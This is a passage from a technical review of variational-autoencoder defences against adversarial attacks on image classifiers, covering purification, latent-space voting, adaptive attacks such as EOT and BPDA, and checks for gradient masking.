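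A cruder approach is to enlarge the change made by a finished attack. Its highest success rate was 64% on MNIST, with the change doubled, and 85% on CIFAR-10, with the change 2.8 times as large. Enlarging the change further pushed images into a third class. Cao and Gong object that some of the altered digits no longer looked like the original digit, so the real success rate was lower. The objection is reasonable for MNIST but weaker for CIFAR-10, where the enlarged change averages about 0.02 per value, still below 8/255. The survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a later attack, OPTMARGIN, which fools the classifier on several shifted copies of an image at once and got past the region-based vote with little distortion.

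Cao and Gong suggest, as future work, voting over the part of a region that lies on the manifold of natural images. A VAE's neighbours are roughly samples from that part. Their results are little evidence of how well this would work, though, because their random points are the original image plus pixel noise, whereas VAE neighbours can differ in content.

### When a reconstruction keeps the right label

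Yang and colleagues give conditions under which a purified image is certain to receive the right label. Their classifier $h$ takes the latent code as input instead of the decoded image. The conditions involve two distances, $\kappa$ and $\tau$. The reconstruction error on the unattacked image $x$ is $\kappa = \|x - g(e(x))\|$, where $e$ is the encoder and $g$ is the decoder. The distance $\tau$ is how far the image can change in any direction before a person would label it differently. The classifier must also be *semantically consistent*, meaning that $h(z)$ is the label a person would give to the decoded image $g(z)$ for every code $z$.

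Suppose that the attacker adds a change of size at most $(\tau-\kappa)/2$, and the defender adds a correction that is no larger. Suppose also that the corrected image has a reconstruction error of at most $\kappa$. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the original image to the final reconstruction is at most

$$\frac{\tau-\kappa}{2} + \frac{\tau-\kappa}{2} + \kappa = \tau$$

A person would therefore still give the reconstruction the original label, and a consistent classifier would give it the same label. With perfect reconstruction, the guarantee covers attacks up to $\tau/2$. It shrinks as reconstructions get worse and disappears at $\kappa = \tau$.

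By the same reasoning, a high reconstruction error is a warning sign. An attack of at most $(\tau-\kappa)/2$ can fool a consistent classifier only if it pushes the reconstruction error above $(\tau+\kappa)/2$, which is more than the error on the unattacked image. Yang and colleagues therefore correct the input by searching for a small change that lowers the VAE's loss, using a method much like PGD but for defence. On CIFAR-10 they take 32 steps from each of 16 random starts and keep the best result. The guarantee does not cover an ordinary VAE defence, because it only encodes and decodes the input.

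The conditions are demanding even for digits. Yang and colleagues cite 85/255 as an $\ell_\infty$ change that does not alter how a person reads an MNIST digit. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any pixel, so the guarantee no longer holds if the VAE's blurring changes even one pixel at the edge of a stroke by more than a third of the brightness range. The defence may still work in that case, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

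Consistency is even harder to achieve with an unmodified base classifier. The label that the classifier gives to $g(z)$ then takes the place of $h(z)$, so that label would have to match a person's for every image the decoder can produce. Training the VAE and the classifier separately does not ensure this. Yang and colleagues approximate consistency by training them together on the same codes.

One experiment tested whether this mattered by comparing the VAE with an ordinary autoencoder whose classifier had no such link to the decoder. Both used purification that minimised only the reconstruction error. The attacker knew about the purification but approximated its gradients by treating it as a step that leaves the image unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary autoencoder classified 0.70% of attacked images correctly and the VAE 43.02%. On photographs of house numbers, the scores were 7.65% and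 66.68%. On MNIST, the ordinary autoencoder did better, with 77.41% against 68.03%, although the VAE reached 83.08% when purification used its full loss. Consistency seems to matter most on harder images, which would make sense if the classifier and decoder are usually consistent on easy images anyway.

A larger version, with the standard network ResNet-50 as its encoder, scored 57.15% on CIFAR-10 under the same kind of attack with a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 94.82% to 85.12%, and the method took roughly a hundred times as long to run as the undefended model. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 72.37% to 42.96%, and accuracy under attack was 16.87%. Yang and colleagues attribute these much weaker results to the training data, which has 500 images per class compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. A better approximation of the gradients could lower the accuracy under attack on both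 datasets. The method also classifies only one carefully corrected image per input, so the results support returning to the surface but not voting there.

### What a majority adds

Suppose that the base classifier labels each of 11 neighbours correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that a majority is correct is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{11-k}$$

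For $p = 0.7$ this is about 92%, a large gain over a single neighbour. For $p = 0.4$ it is about 25%, which is worse than a single neighbour. (With more than two classes the correct label can sometimes win without a majority, so the real figures may be a little higher.)

The neighbours are not independent in the way that this calculation needs. Each one gets fresh random noise, but all of them come from one encoded input. If the encoder places that input badly, every neighbour is more likely to be misclassified. An average $p$ of 0.7 can therefore hide large differences between images. For example, suppose the neighbours are classified correctly 90% of the time for two thirds of the images and 30% of the time for the other third. The average is still 0.7, but a vote of eleven neighbours is almost always right on the first group and right only 8% of the time on the second. Its overall accuracy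 is 69%, slightly worse than the 70% from a single neighbour.

Statisticians often express this kind of overlap as an effective number of votes:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation, over all images, between the correctness of two neighbours of the same image. In the example $\rho$ is about 0.38, so the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with 2.3 independent neighbours. Even an unlimited number of neighbours would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. If $\rho = 1$, the neighbours are all right or all wrong together, and the vote is no more accurate than a single neighbour.

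Highly correlated errors among the neighbours may explain why Akbarian and colleagues' vote was no more accurate than a single reconstruction, at 78%, when the classifier labelled the purified images directly. Ten neighbours with that accuracy and independent errors would produce a correct majority about 95% of the time. Most of the remaining errors were probably on images that the classifier would get wrong in almost any version. An attacker who targets the whole system could deliberately create more shared errors.

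More noise in the latent space would lower the correlation, but it would also lower $p$. If the error lies in the centre of the cloud, spreading the samples around that centre helps only when they spread far enough to reach the correct region.

### A small change to the image can move the code

An attacker can produce exactly this kind of shared error by attacking the encoder. Willetts and colleagues describe the standard method, in which the attacker picks a target image $x^t$ and looks for a distortion $d$ that minimises

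$$\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x+d)\,\|\,q(z \mid x^t)\right) + \lambda\|d\|_2$$

The first term measures how far the distribution of codes for the distorted image is from that for the target. The second penalises large distortions, with weight $\lambda$. When the first term reaches zero, the encoder gives both images the same distribution, and every neighbour is a picture of the target. The base classifier labels each neighbour correctly for what it shows, but the vote is wrong for the original image. Because the vote is unanimous, a threshold on agreement would not catch the attack. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the base classifier.

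Yang and colleagues showed that a VAE can amplify a small change to its input. On photographs of faces, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, their attack could change each value by at most 8, so the mean squared change was at most 64. The mean squared difference between the reconstructions before and after the attack was about 417. Purifying the input first reduced this difference to about 34.

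Willetts and colleagues tried to make the encoder harder to attack by changing how it is trained. They increased the penalty on *total correlation*, a measure of how far the coordinates of the codes are from being independent across the whole dataset. This made attacks harder on images of simple shapes, chairs and faces, but reconstructions got worse. In many cases, too large a penalty made attacks easier again because the encoder began to give all images similar clouds. Their second design, the Seatbelt-VAE, adds several layers of codes, and its reconstructions are about as good as a standard VAE's, or better.

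The benefit of the penalty may depend on the data. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak found no consistent improvement from it in VAEs with a single layer of codes. Their repair is the random walk that moves a code to a more probable place. It favours codes with a high value of $p(x^a \mid z)\,p(z)$, where $x^a$ is the attacked image. Such codes are probable under the prior and decode to something close to the attacked image. Because the attacked image looks almost exactly like the original, they should decode to something like the original too.

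They also prove a bound, with three parts, on the distance between the corrected codes and the codes the encoder would have given the unattacked image. One part shrinks as the walk gets longer, and another shrinks as the attack gets smaller. The third is the gap between the encoder's distribution of codes for the unattacked image and the ideal one, and a longer walk does not remove it. The part that depends on the attack is known to be small only for very small attacks, so the theorem gives no figure for attacks of realistic size.

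In Kuzina and colleagues' experiments, the random walk restored reconstructions better than it restored classification accuracy. For MNIST with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, the similarity between reconstructions of attacked and unattacked images rose from 0.36 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. A classifier that read the codes was correct on only 19% of attacked digits after the repair, up from 5%. With no attack, its accuracy fell from 90% to 76%, even though the reconstructions of unattacked digits improved. Because the images recovered better than the codes, a defence that classifies decoded images might gain more than these accuracies suggest, but they did not test one. The attacks in these experiments were built without accounting for the random walk. When the attacker did account for it, constructing a successful attack on the encoder became much harder, although Kuzina and colleagues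 used only PGD and acknowledge that more sophisticated adaptive attacks exist.

More recently, *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) trains the encoder of the pretrained VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion on attacked images. For each training image, PGD finds a change within 8/255 that spoils the reconstruction, and the encoder learns to reconstruct the clean image from the altered one. An extra loss term keeps the codes for clean images close to the old ones, so that the unchanged decoder still works on them. The paper tested the result on images altered by PhotoGuard, which makes small changes to photographs to stop people from editing them with AI. The squared pixel error of the reconstructions fell by about 82%, and the LPIPS distance fell from 0.67 to 0.32.

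A vote needs this property, since a small change to the image should leave the centre of the neighbours roughly where it was. But the paper tests image reconstruction, generation and editing, and does not defend a classifier. Training on attacks also gives no firm limit on how far the code can move, which a proof would require.

### Misclassified images on the surface

Even a perfect encoder and decoder would not help if the classifier makes mistakes on the surface. An *on-manifold adversarial example* is an image that looks natural and lies on the surface but still gets the wrong label. Projection does not move it, because it is already on the surface. Dia and colleagues produce such images with a modified VAE that changes the codes while keeping them on the learned surface. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches a VAE's latent space for codes whose decoded images fool a classifier.

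On-manifold adversarial examples, which lie on the surface formed by natural images, may be quite common. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* made them in two ways, one of which used a generative model, and found that they fooled classifiers more often than off-manifold examples did. Nobody knows the true surface for real photographs, so some of these images may lie slightly off it. This hardly matters for a VAE defence, which depends on whether the classifier errs on images that the decoder can produce.

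Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, argue that on-manifold examples are ordinary classification errors found by deliberate search. An image on the surface could appear in a test set, so a classifier that gets it wrong has failed to generalise. In their experiments with images of letters, more training data reduced both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, and the two were closely related. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing, where their generative models approximated the surface less well. On this view, the remedy is a better classifier, and putting a VAE in front of the old one does not fix these errors.

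A vote could still correct some of these errors. If the misclassified codes form a small pocket inside the correct region, most of the neighbours will fall outside the pocket and receive the right label. This would be an advantage over a single reconstruction, but it disappears if the pocket is wider than the spread of the neighbours or if the image lies near a boundary between classes. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) examined the second possibility with artificial drawings of curves, for which the exact surface is known. The classifier had to decide whether a curve crossed itself. The on-manifold errors were closer to the boundary between the two answers than typical drawings were, though not as close as the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Some neighbours of such a drawing could therefore fall across the boundary, where the label wrongly given to the original drawing is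 correct.

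## What did VAE defences achieve in their authors' own tests?

Apart from the version by Akbarian and colleagues, published VAE defences use only parts of the consensus method. Some generate several similar images but classify only one, while another makes a single reconstruction and has several classifiers vote on it. In their developers' own tests, most of these defences restored much of the accuracy lost to attacks. But most of the tests used attacks computed on the base classifier alone, so they mainly show how well a defence works against an attacker who does not know about the VAE.

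Nearly all of these results date from 2018 to 2024. They belong to the field's history, and the earliest of them predate AutoAttack.

The tests repeatedly use the same few attacks: PGD, the Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on their panda image, and iterative FGSM repeats it in smaller steps.

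### Many similar faces, one of them classified

Zhou and colleagues use a VAE called A-VAE to generate 1,000 similar faces, and they classify only the one nearest in pixel distance. A-VAE first shrinks the photograph to 32 by 32 pixels, which weakens the attacker's change, and then generates a face of 128 by 128 pixels with new detail. They trained the decoder as in a GAN, without the usual reconstruction error, because a network trained to copy its input faithfully would also copy an attacker's change.

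The task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The test used 6,000 pairs from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection, half of them showing the same person. Without an attack, A-VAE lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 96.3%. All the loss came from same-person pairs, where accuracy fell to 92.7%, which suggests that some generated faces no longer looked like the person in the photograph. Zhou and colleagues also show that different codes for one photograph produce eyebrows, eyes, noses and mouths different enough to suggest different people. A vote over such faces could be split among several identities, so choosing the nearest face makes sense for this task.

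A-VAE worked well against an attacker who knew the face recogniser but not the defence. PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the undefended recogniser's accuracy to 0.3%, and A-VAE raised it to 82.8%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, A-VAE raised accuracy from 0.8% to 61.0%.

In a second test, the attacker also knew about A-VAE. Choosing the nearest face has no usable gradient, so Zhou and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes gradients through a smooth stand-in for such a step. Accuracy under PGD fell to 57.3%. They conclude that A-VAE does not depend entirely on gradient masking, but this accuracy is only 7.3 points above what a system would score by answering "different people" every time. FGSM with the same budget lowered accuracy slightly further, to 55.2%. PGD's many small steps should do at least as well as FGSM's one large step, so PGD was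 probably following unreliable gradients. Zhou and colleagues describe using EOT on a competing defence with random noise, but only BPDA on their own, although A-VAE draws 1,000 random codes. A better attack would probably have pushed accuracy below 57.3%.

They also tried an on-manifold attack, which changes the code of a face instead of its pixels. A-VAE classified 66.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.0% for the best of the other defences. Some of the altered faces looked different from the originals, which may explain part of the remaining error.

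Another experiment varied the size to which A-VAE shrinks its input. Larger inputs gave better accuracy on unattacked faces but let more of the attack through. At 16 by 16 pixels, the network made little use of the input and generated unrelated faces. Smaller inputs also made the faces generated from a single input vary more. Voting over neighbours would involve the same trade-off, because discarding more of the input removes more of the attack but makes the neighbours less faithful to the original.

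### Disagreement as a warning

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*, do classify every image they generate, but they use the labels to detect attacks instead of returning a consensus label. Their encoder finds a code $w$ from which StyleGAN2 can reproduce the input. They then move the code along a direction $a$ that changes one inessential feature, such as a person's smile or the thickness of a pen stroke:

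$$w_i = w + \gamma_i a$$

Each value of $\gamma_i$ gives one edited copy $\hat{x}_i$, and they make 1,000 copies per image. The detector measures the share of the $V$ copies that receive the same label as the input itself:

$$\text{consistency}(x) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\mathbf{1}\left[C(\hat{x}_i) = C(x)\right]$$

Here $C(\cdot)$ is the label the classifier assigns. The system rejects the input if this share falls below a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set using only unattacked images. Consistency averaged almost 100% for unattacked images and less than 20% for attacked ones.

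The attackers in the main tests did not know about the detector. On MNIST, it caught 99.6% of Carlini–Wagner attacks and accepted 99.9% of unattacked images. On face photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it caught 92% of attacks and accepted 99.3% of unattacked images. Because it wrongly rejects 0.7% of unattacked photographs, it would raise seven or eight false alarms for every attack it caught if one photograph in a thousand were attacked.

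The size of the edits matters in the same way as the noise size $s$ in a VAE vote. Wang and colleagues limited the edits to a fraction of the feature's natural variance, 25% by default. At 10%, the detector still caught more than 85% of attacks and accepted more than 99% of unattacked images. Larger edits made the labels less consistent for both kinds of image, so detection became less accurate. The method is also slow, because it refines each image's code with 700 optimisation steps before making any copies.

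These results only partly support using a vote. The detector works if the copies stop receiving the attacker's label, but a vote needs most of them to receive the correct one. In an example with one face, the copies returned to the correct label when the attack was an iterative version of FGSM. For other attacks, only some copies did, and the rest received labels that were neither correct nor the attacker's. A vote could still mislabel such images, while the detector would correctly reject them.

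To fool the classifier undetected, an attacker who knows about the detector must make the classifier give the same wrong label to the input and to most of its copies. Wang and colleagues propose a version trained on such attacks, but the detection rates above are for the simpler version against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

### One reconstruction, several classifiers

A vote can also come from different classifiers given the same image. He and Singhal (2021), in *Adversarial Defense Through High Frequency Loss Variational Autoencoder Decoder and Bayesian Update*, make one VAE reconstruction and pass it to a random selection from twelve classifiers. The twelve are four versions each of three standard network designs, all trained on VAE reconstructions. The system then combines the selected classifiers' majority vote with the original classifier's label using Bayes' rule,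 with probabilities estimated from the training images. To reduce blur, the VAE's training loss also compares the edges in the original and reconstructed images.

Voting raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points over the average single classifier. Each extra classifier added less than the one before, as expected if some errors come from detail missing from the shared reconstruction.

In the main tests, the attacker targeted one of three ordinary classifiers and ignored the defence. He and Singhal report more than 93% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, under all four attacks they used. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was on average 25 points higher than with the other methods they compared. On unattacked images, the defended classifiers scored about 91% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on Fashion-MNIST. The classifiers that other researchers used to test *Defense-VAE* and PuVAE,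 another VAE purifier, scored at most 93.5% on unattacked Fashion-MNIST images. Larger networks should do better, but 99% after a lossy reconstruction is hard to explain.

He and Singhal also tested their defence against an attacker with access to the whole system. They joined the VAE to each classifier in turn, attacked each pair, and fed a random mixture of the resulting images to the complete defence. Accuracy fell for this defence and both of its competitors, but this defence stayed roughly 5 to 10 points ahead. The test favours the defence because each image was made to fool only one classifier. A more capable attacker could search for a single change that fools all twelve.

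### Random reconstructions without a vote

Luo and Pfister used a VAE to reconstruct small square patches and joined them, which avoided training a VAE on whole photographs. They averaged the pixels where patches overlapped and hid the seams with a smoothing filter. The filter raised accuracy by about 10 points on both attacked and unattacked images. They also averaged the reconstructions of four VAE versions pixel by pixel and classified the result once.

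Luo and Pfister's largest test used 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels from a 2017 competition. A standard classifier, Inception v3, labelled 94.5% of them correctly before any attack. They measured the size of an attack relative to the image, as $\|\delta\|_2 / \|x\|_2$. For a uniform mid-grey image, changing every value by 8/255 gives a relative size of about 0.063. The table shows the share of images labelled correctly under FGSM, with JPEG compression at two quality settings for comparison.

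| Relative size of attack | No defence | JPEG, quality 23 | JPEG, quality 10 | One VAE, 64-pixel patches | Average of four VAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 35.0% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 84.5% |
| 0.066 | 21.5% | 59.6% | 68.7% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| 0.167 | 25.3% | 40.1% | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.4% |

The VAE did about as well as JPEG compression, which needs no training. Both discard fine detail, which includes the attack's changes. The average of four VAEs beat the single VAE against the weakest attack but did worse against the stronger ones. Luo and Pfister observe that more faithful reconstructions help against small attacks but preserve more of large ones.

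The VAE had a clearer advantage on smaller images. On MNIST, the strongest FGSM attack left 40.8% accuracy with no defence, 50.5% with JPEG at quality 23 and 84.5% with the VAE. On CIFAR-10, at a relative size of 0.064, the corresponding accuracies were 12.4%, 48.3% and 52.1%.

In all of these tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. The VAE for large photographs was trained on patches of the same 1,000 photographs that Luo and Pfister used for testing, so it might do worse on new photographs.

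Serez and colleagues ran a more demanding test. Besides the linear schedule for $\alpha_j$, the share of each level's code that they replace with a random one, they tried a cosine schedule. With the $N$ levels numbered from 0, it is

$$\alpha_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi(j+1)}{N}\right)$$

With 24 levels, this replaces 0.4% of the coarsest code, compared with about 4% under the linear schedule. Both schedules replace the same fraction at the halfway point and at the finest level.

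The attacker had full access to the purifier and the classifier. Because the method draws new codes on every run, Serez and colleagues used EOT with 32 runs per gradient, or as many as their hardware allowed. They combined EOT with the Carlini–Wagner attack and with DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier's boundary as flat and moves the image towards it.

The tests covered three tasks: distinguishing male from female faces, recognising 100 people, and sorting cars into four types. All the purifiers performed similarly on the first task. ND-VAE, an earlier purifier that makes one reconstruction and learns from attacked images, generally did best on the other two. The new method was competitive and needed no training of its own, but redrawing the fine detail did not make it more robust than ND-VAE. Another purifier in the comparison, A-VAE, often produced output that looked much like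 its input, so it may have changed too little of the attacked image.

Each of these tests used only 100 images. When an attack succeeds on about half of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between the defences may be due to chance.

Serez and colleagues also tested the assumption that coarse codes matter most for the label. They tried 512 random sets of mixing weights and measured how strongly accuracy correlated with a steady rise in the weights from coarse to fine. The correlation was 0.61 for recognising people, 0.27 for male and female faces, and 0.21 for cars. For the last two tasks, an automatic search selected certain codes at intermediate levels to preserve. A defender who wants varied neighbours would therefore have to find out, for each task, which codes can change without changing the label.

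### A single repaired image

*Defense-VAE* trains a VAE directly to turn attacked images back into clean ones. The training set contains twelve attacked versions of each clean image, made with three kinds of attack.

The defence raised average accuracy across several classifiers and the three attacks from 7.6% to 94.9% on MNIST and from 10.3% to 79.2% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it raised average accuracy from 5.4% to 44.3%, or to 50.4% after the VAE and classifier were trained further together. The CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged 78.6% without an attack. The budget for FGSM was 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, so the modest CIFAR-10 result is partly due to an unusually strong attack.

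The test attacks were of the same kinds as those in the training set, which made accuracy much higher. When the Fashion-MNIST training set left out the Carlini–Wagner attack, average accuracy under that attack was 38% instead of 84%, even with classifiers retrained on the VAE's output. Adding DeepFool, which changes images in similar ways, to that training set raised accuracy to 82%. The headline figures therefore may not hold if the defender cannot predict the attack.

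The CIFAR-10 results show the same weakness. The paper tested FGSM images made on a substitute classifier by an attacker without access to the real one. The undefended classifiers labelled 12.2% of these images correctly, compared with 6.6% when the attacker used the real classifiers. But the defended system did worse on the substitute's images, with an accuracy of 34.9%, compared with 45.8% for the same two classifiers under the direct attack that the VAE had learned to repair.

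*PuVAE* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2019) generates one candidate image for each class. Both the encoder and the decoder receive a class label, so for a handwritten digit the system generates the closest 0 it can, the closest 1, and so on up to 9. It passes the candidate with the smallest pixel error to the classifier. A vote over the ten candidates would be pointless, because each is meant to show a different class. Selecting the nearest candidate in effect chooses the label, and the base classifier mostly has to recognise the digit the decoder generated.

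The attacks in this test targeted only the classifier. PuVAE kept accuracy between 81% and 93% on MNIST, and between 45% and 81% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed between 32% and 36% under four quite different attacks, though the classifiers scored 80% to 82% on unattacked images. Since the type of attack hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, poor reconstructions were probably the main limit there. Small photographs vary far more within a class than digits do, so a decoder has more trouble producing recognisable versions of them.

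Both methods were promoted as faster than Defense-GAN, an earlier purifier that has no encoder and searches for a suitable code by repeated optimisation. In their own tests, *Defense-VAE* was about 50 times as fast and PuVAE about 130 times. A consensus over ten neighbours would keep much of that advantage.

The more recent *Def-VAE* (Li, Wu and Yan, 2025) describes a defence that trains only on unattacked images, which avoids the need to predict the attack. The defence learns how these images are distributed, uses latent codes to recognise abnormal inputs, and tries to recover their original class. The paper reports high success rates against various attacks on several data sets. An attack on the encoder might still give an altered image a code that looks normal.

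Later work has tested *Defense-VAE* under harder conditions. Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026), in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, combine a VAE purifier with a detector that rejects images whose codes lie far from normal ones. Under white-box PGD on CIFAR-10, their method had a success rate of 30.28%, about 30 percentage points above that of *Defense-VAE*, which must therefore have stopped almost none of the attacks. *Defense-VAE*'s own paper reported 44%, but the attacks and budgets differed. The 30.28% rate is also not directly comparable with robust accuracy, because the system can reject an image as well as classify it.

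### Easy images and unaware attackers

The table shows some of the main results. The figures for *Defense-VAE* are averages over three attacks, and those for PuVAE are averages over two classifiers.

| Defence | Images | Attack and budget | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Did the attacker know the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Pairs of faces | PGD, 8/255 | 0.3% | 82.8% | No |
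| Zhou and colleagues | Pairs of faces | PGD, 8/255 | 0.3% | 57.3% | Yes |
| Luo and Pfister | CIFAR-10 | FGSM, about 8/255 | 12.4% | 52.1% | No |
| *Defense-VAE* | MNIST | FGSM and a noisy variant, about 77/255; Carlini–Wagner | 7.6% | 94.9% | No |
| *Defense-VAE* | CIFAR-10 | The same three attacks | 5.4% | 44.3% | No |
| Hwang and colleagues | MNIST | Iterative FGSM, about 77/255 | 0.0% | 92.3% | No |
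| Hwang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Iterative FGSM, about 15/255 | 0.4% | 35.0% | No |

The highest scores come from MNIST, whose digits remain recognisable when blurred. The two defences with results on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 were more than 50 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10. *Defense-VAE* reached 91.6% accuracy on colour photographs of faces, but the classifier only had to tell male faces from female ones, and guessing would be right about half the time. The tests on larger images used simple tasks, few test images, or a single kind of subject such as faces or cars.

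Most of the attackers also didn't know about the defence. In the only pair of rows that differ in this respect, A-VAE scored 25 points lower when the attacker knew about it, even though the attack seems to have had trouble with its gradients. None of the CIFAR-10 figures comes from running AutoAttack on the whole system with a budget of 8/255, so they can't be compared with the results that Bunzel compiled for robust CIFAR-10 models.

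## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

An attacker who knows the whole defence can treat the encoder, decoder and base classifier as a single function and search for an input that fools it. Researchers have attacked VAE classifiers, random ensembles and several kinds of purifier this way, and most turned out to be much weaker than their developers had reported. None of these systems is exactly a vote over VAE neighbours, but each shares some features with that defence.

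### Gradients through the whole system

Once the random noise is fixed, every neighbour comes from a chain of smooth functions, so an attacker can compute how each pixel of the input affects the classifier's loss. Suppose that the defender uses noise of a fixed size, so that $z_i = \mu(x) + s\,\xi_i$, and write $\ell_i$ for the loss on neighbour $\hat{x}_i$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x \ell_i = J_\mu(x)^{\top}\, J_g(z_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\hat{x}_i} \ell_i$$

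where a Jacobian $J$ is the table of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. From right to left, the factors show how the loss depends on the neighbour's pixels, how those pixels depend on the code, and how the centre of the codes depends on the input. Standard machine-learning software computes the product automatically.

The encoder's factor, $J_\mu(x)$, is the same for every neighbour. With codes of 128 numbers, the gradients for all the neighbours therefore lie in the same subspace of at most 128 dimensions, although a small colour image has 3,072 values. The gradients can still point in different directions within that subspace, but the range of possible directions is smaller than if each neighbour had its own encoder.

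The defender draws fresh noise for every prediction, so a gradient computed from one draw is only an estimate. EOT averages many of them:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[L(x,\xi)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(x,\xi_j)$$

The random error in this average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples, so averaging 100 samples reduces the error to about a tenth of that from a single sample. An attack with 100 steps and 20 samples per step takes 2,000 forward and backward passes through the decoder and classifier for each image. This is slow but feasible for models of ordinary size.

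To get around a majority vote, the attacker can target an average of the classifier's losses or probabilities over the neighbours. If the attacker averages the losses, neighbours that already have the wrong label still contribute strong gradients. If the attacker averages the probabilities and then takes the loss, most of the gradient comes from neighbours the classifier is unsure about, whose votes could still change. An attacker can try both and keep the one that changes more votes.

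For other steps without usable gradients, an attacker can use BPDA, which runs the real step in the forward pass but uses the derivative of a smooth substitute in the backward pass. For a purifier, a common substitute is the identity function, which treats the purified image as if it were the input.

An attacker rarely needs BPDA's approximate gradients for a VAE, and using them can make an attack much weaker. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compared BPDA with exact gradients on a diffusion-based purifier. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.1% under BPDA and 41.8% with exact gradients.

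### Gradient masking and how to notice it

Exact gradients can mislead too, because a defence may mask them. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case among VAEs built for image compression. The defence compresses and reconstructs each image, then classifies the result, without random noise or a vote. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs for two of these VAEs, Hyperprior and CRDR, under ten-step attacks with a budget of 4/255.

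| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| PGD that ignores the VAE | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| PGD with exact gradients | 78.8% | 35.9% |
| BPDA with the identity function | 10.9% | 56.4% |
| BPDA with a network trained to imitate the VAE | 1.0% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior offers almost no protection, but it looks almost perfectly robust if it is tested only with exact gradients. When Räber and colleagues replaced those gradients with random numbers in a 400-step attack, accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 78.9% for the real gradients, so the real ones were of no use to the attacker. For CRDR, by contrast, exact gradients give the strongest attack in the table. A fair test of a VAE defence therefore has to include both attacks that use exact gradients and attacks that don't.

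In the Hyperprior column, an attacker who ignores the defence does better than one who uses its gradients, which is a typical warning sign of gradient masking. Another is accuracy that stays high under a very large budget. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier should do better than guessing. Other signs are random search that beats gradient-based attacks and a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, as happened with Zhou and colleagues' A-VAE.

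Researchers can also plot the loss over a small flat slice of image space. An attack that follows the gradient increases the loss on a smooth surface, but gets stuck on one covered in narrow spikes. Randomness in the defence is a common cause of these spikes.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues look for masking by testing the attack itself. For each image, they take random points well inside the budget and others on its edge. They replace the defended network's last layer with one trained to tell the two groups apart, and keep the other layers unchanged. The new network gives the points on the edge a different label from the original image, so adversarial examples certainly exist. If the attack used in the original evaluation can't find one, it is too weak to show that the defence is robust. They also run a random search to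 check that the task is not trivial.

Eleven of thirteen published defences had evaluations that failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. Failing the test means the reported accuracy is not good evidence that a defence is strong, though it doesn't prove the defence is weak. To apply the test to a VAE vote, a tester could keep the encoder and decoder and retrain only the classifier's final layer, although random neighbours may make it hard to separate the two groups of points perfectly.

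### How many samples each side uses

The attacker computes a change on one set of random samples, and the defender classifies the result with another. Däubener and Fischer, in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out what this mismatch is worth to the defender. Let $m_c(x)$ be the margin by which the correct class beats class $c$, averaged over the defender's samples. If the scores are linear functions of the image, a change $\delta$ fails exactly when every wrong class $c$ satisfies

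$$\frac{m_c(x)}{\|\nabla m_c(x)\|_2\,\cos\alpha_c} > \|\delta\|_2$$

Here $\alpha_c$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the direction that reduces the margin fastest. If $\delta$ points exactly in that direction, the cosine of $\alpha_c$ is 1. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the attacker needs a change twice as large. At 90 degrees or more, a change of any size fails to reach class $c$.

More samples help the attacker choose a better attack direction, but not a perfect one, because the defender's samples are random too. When the defender uses more samples, averaging removes random parts of the defender's gradient. This brings the gradient closer to the attack direction but also makes it shorter, so each unit of change reduces the margin by less. These two effects cancel on average, so the product $\|\nabla m_c\|_2 \cos\alpha_c$ stays the same on average.

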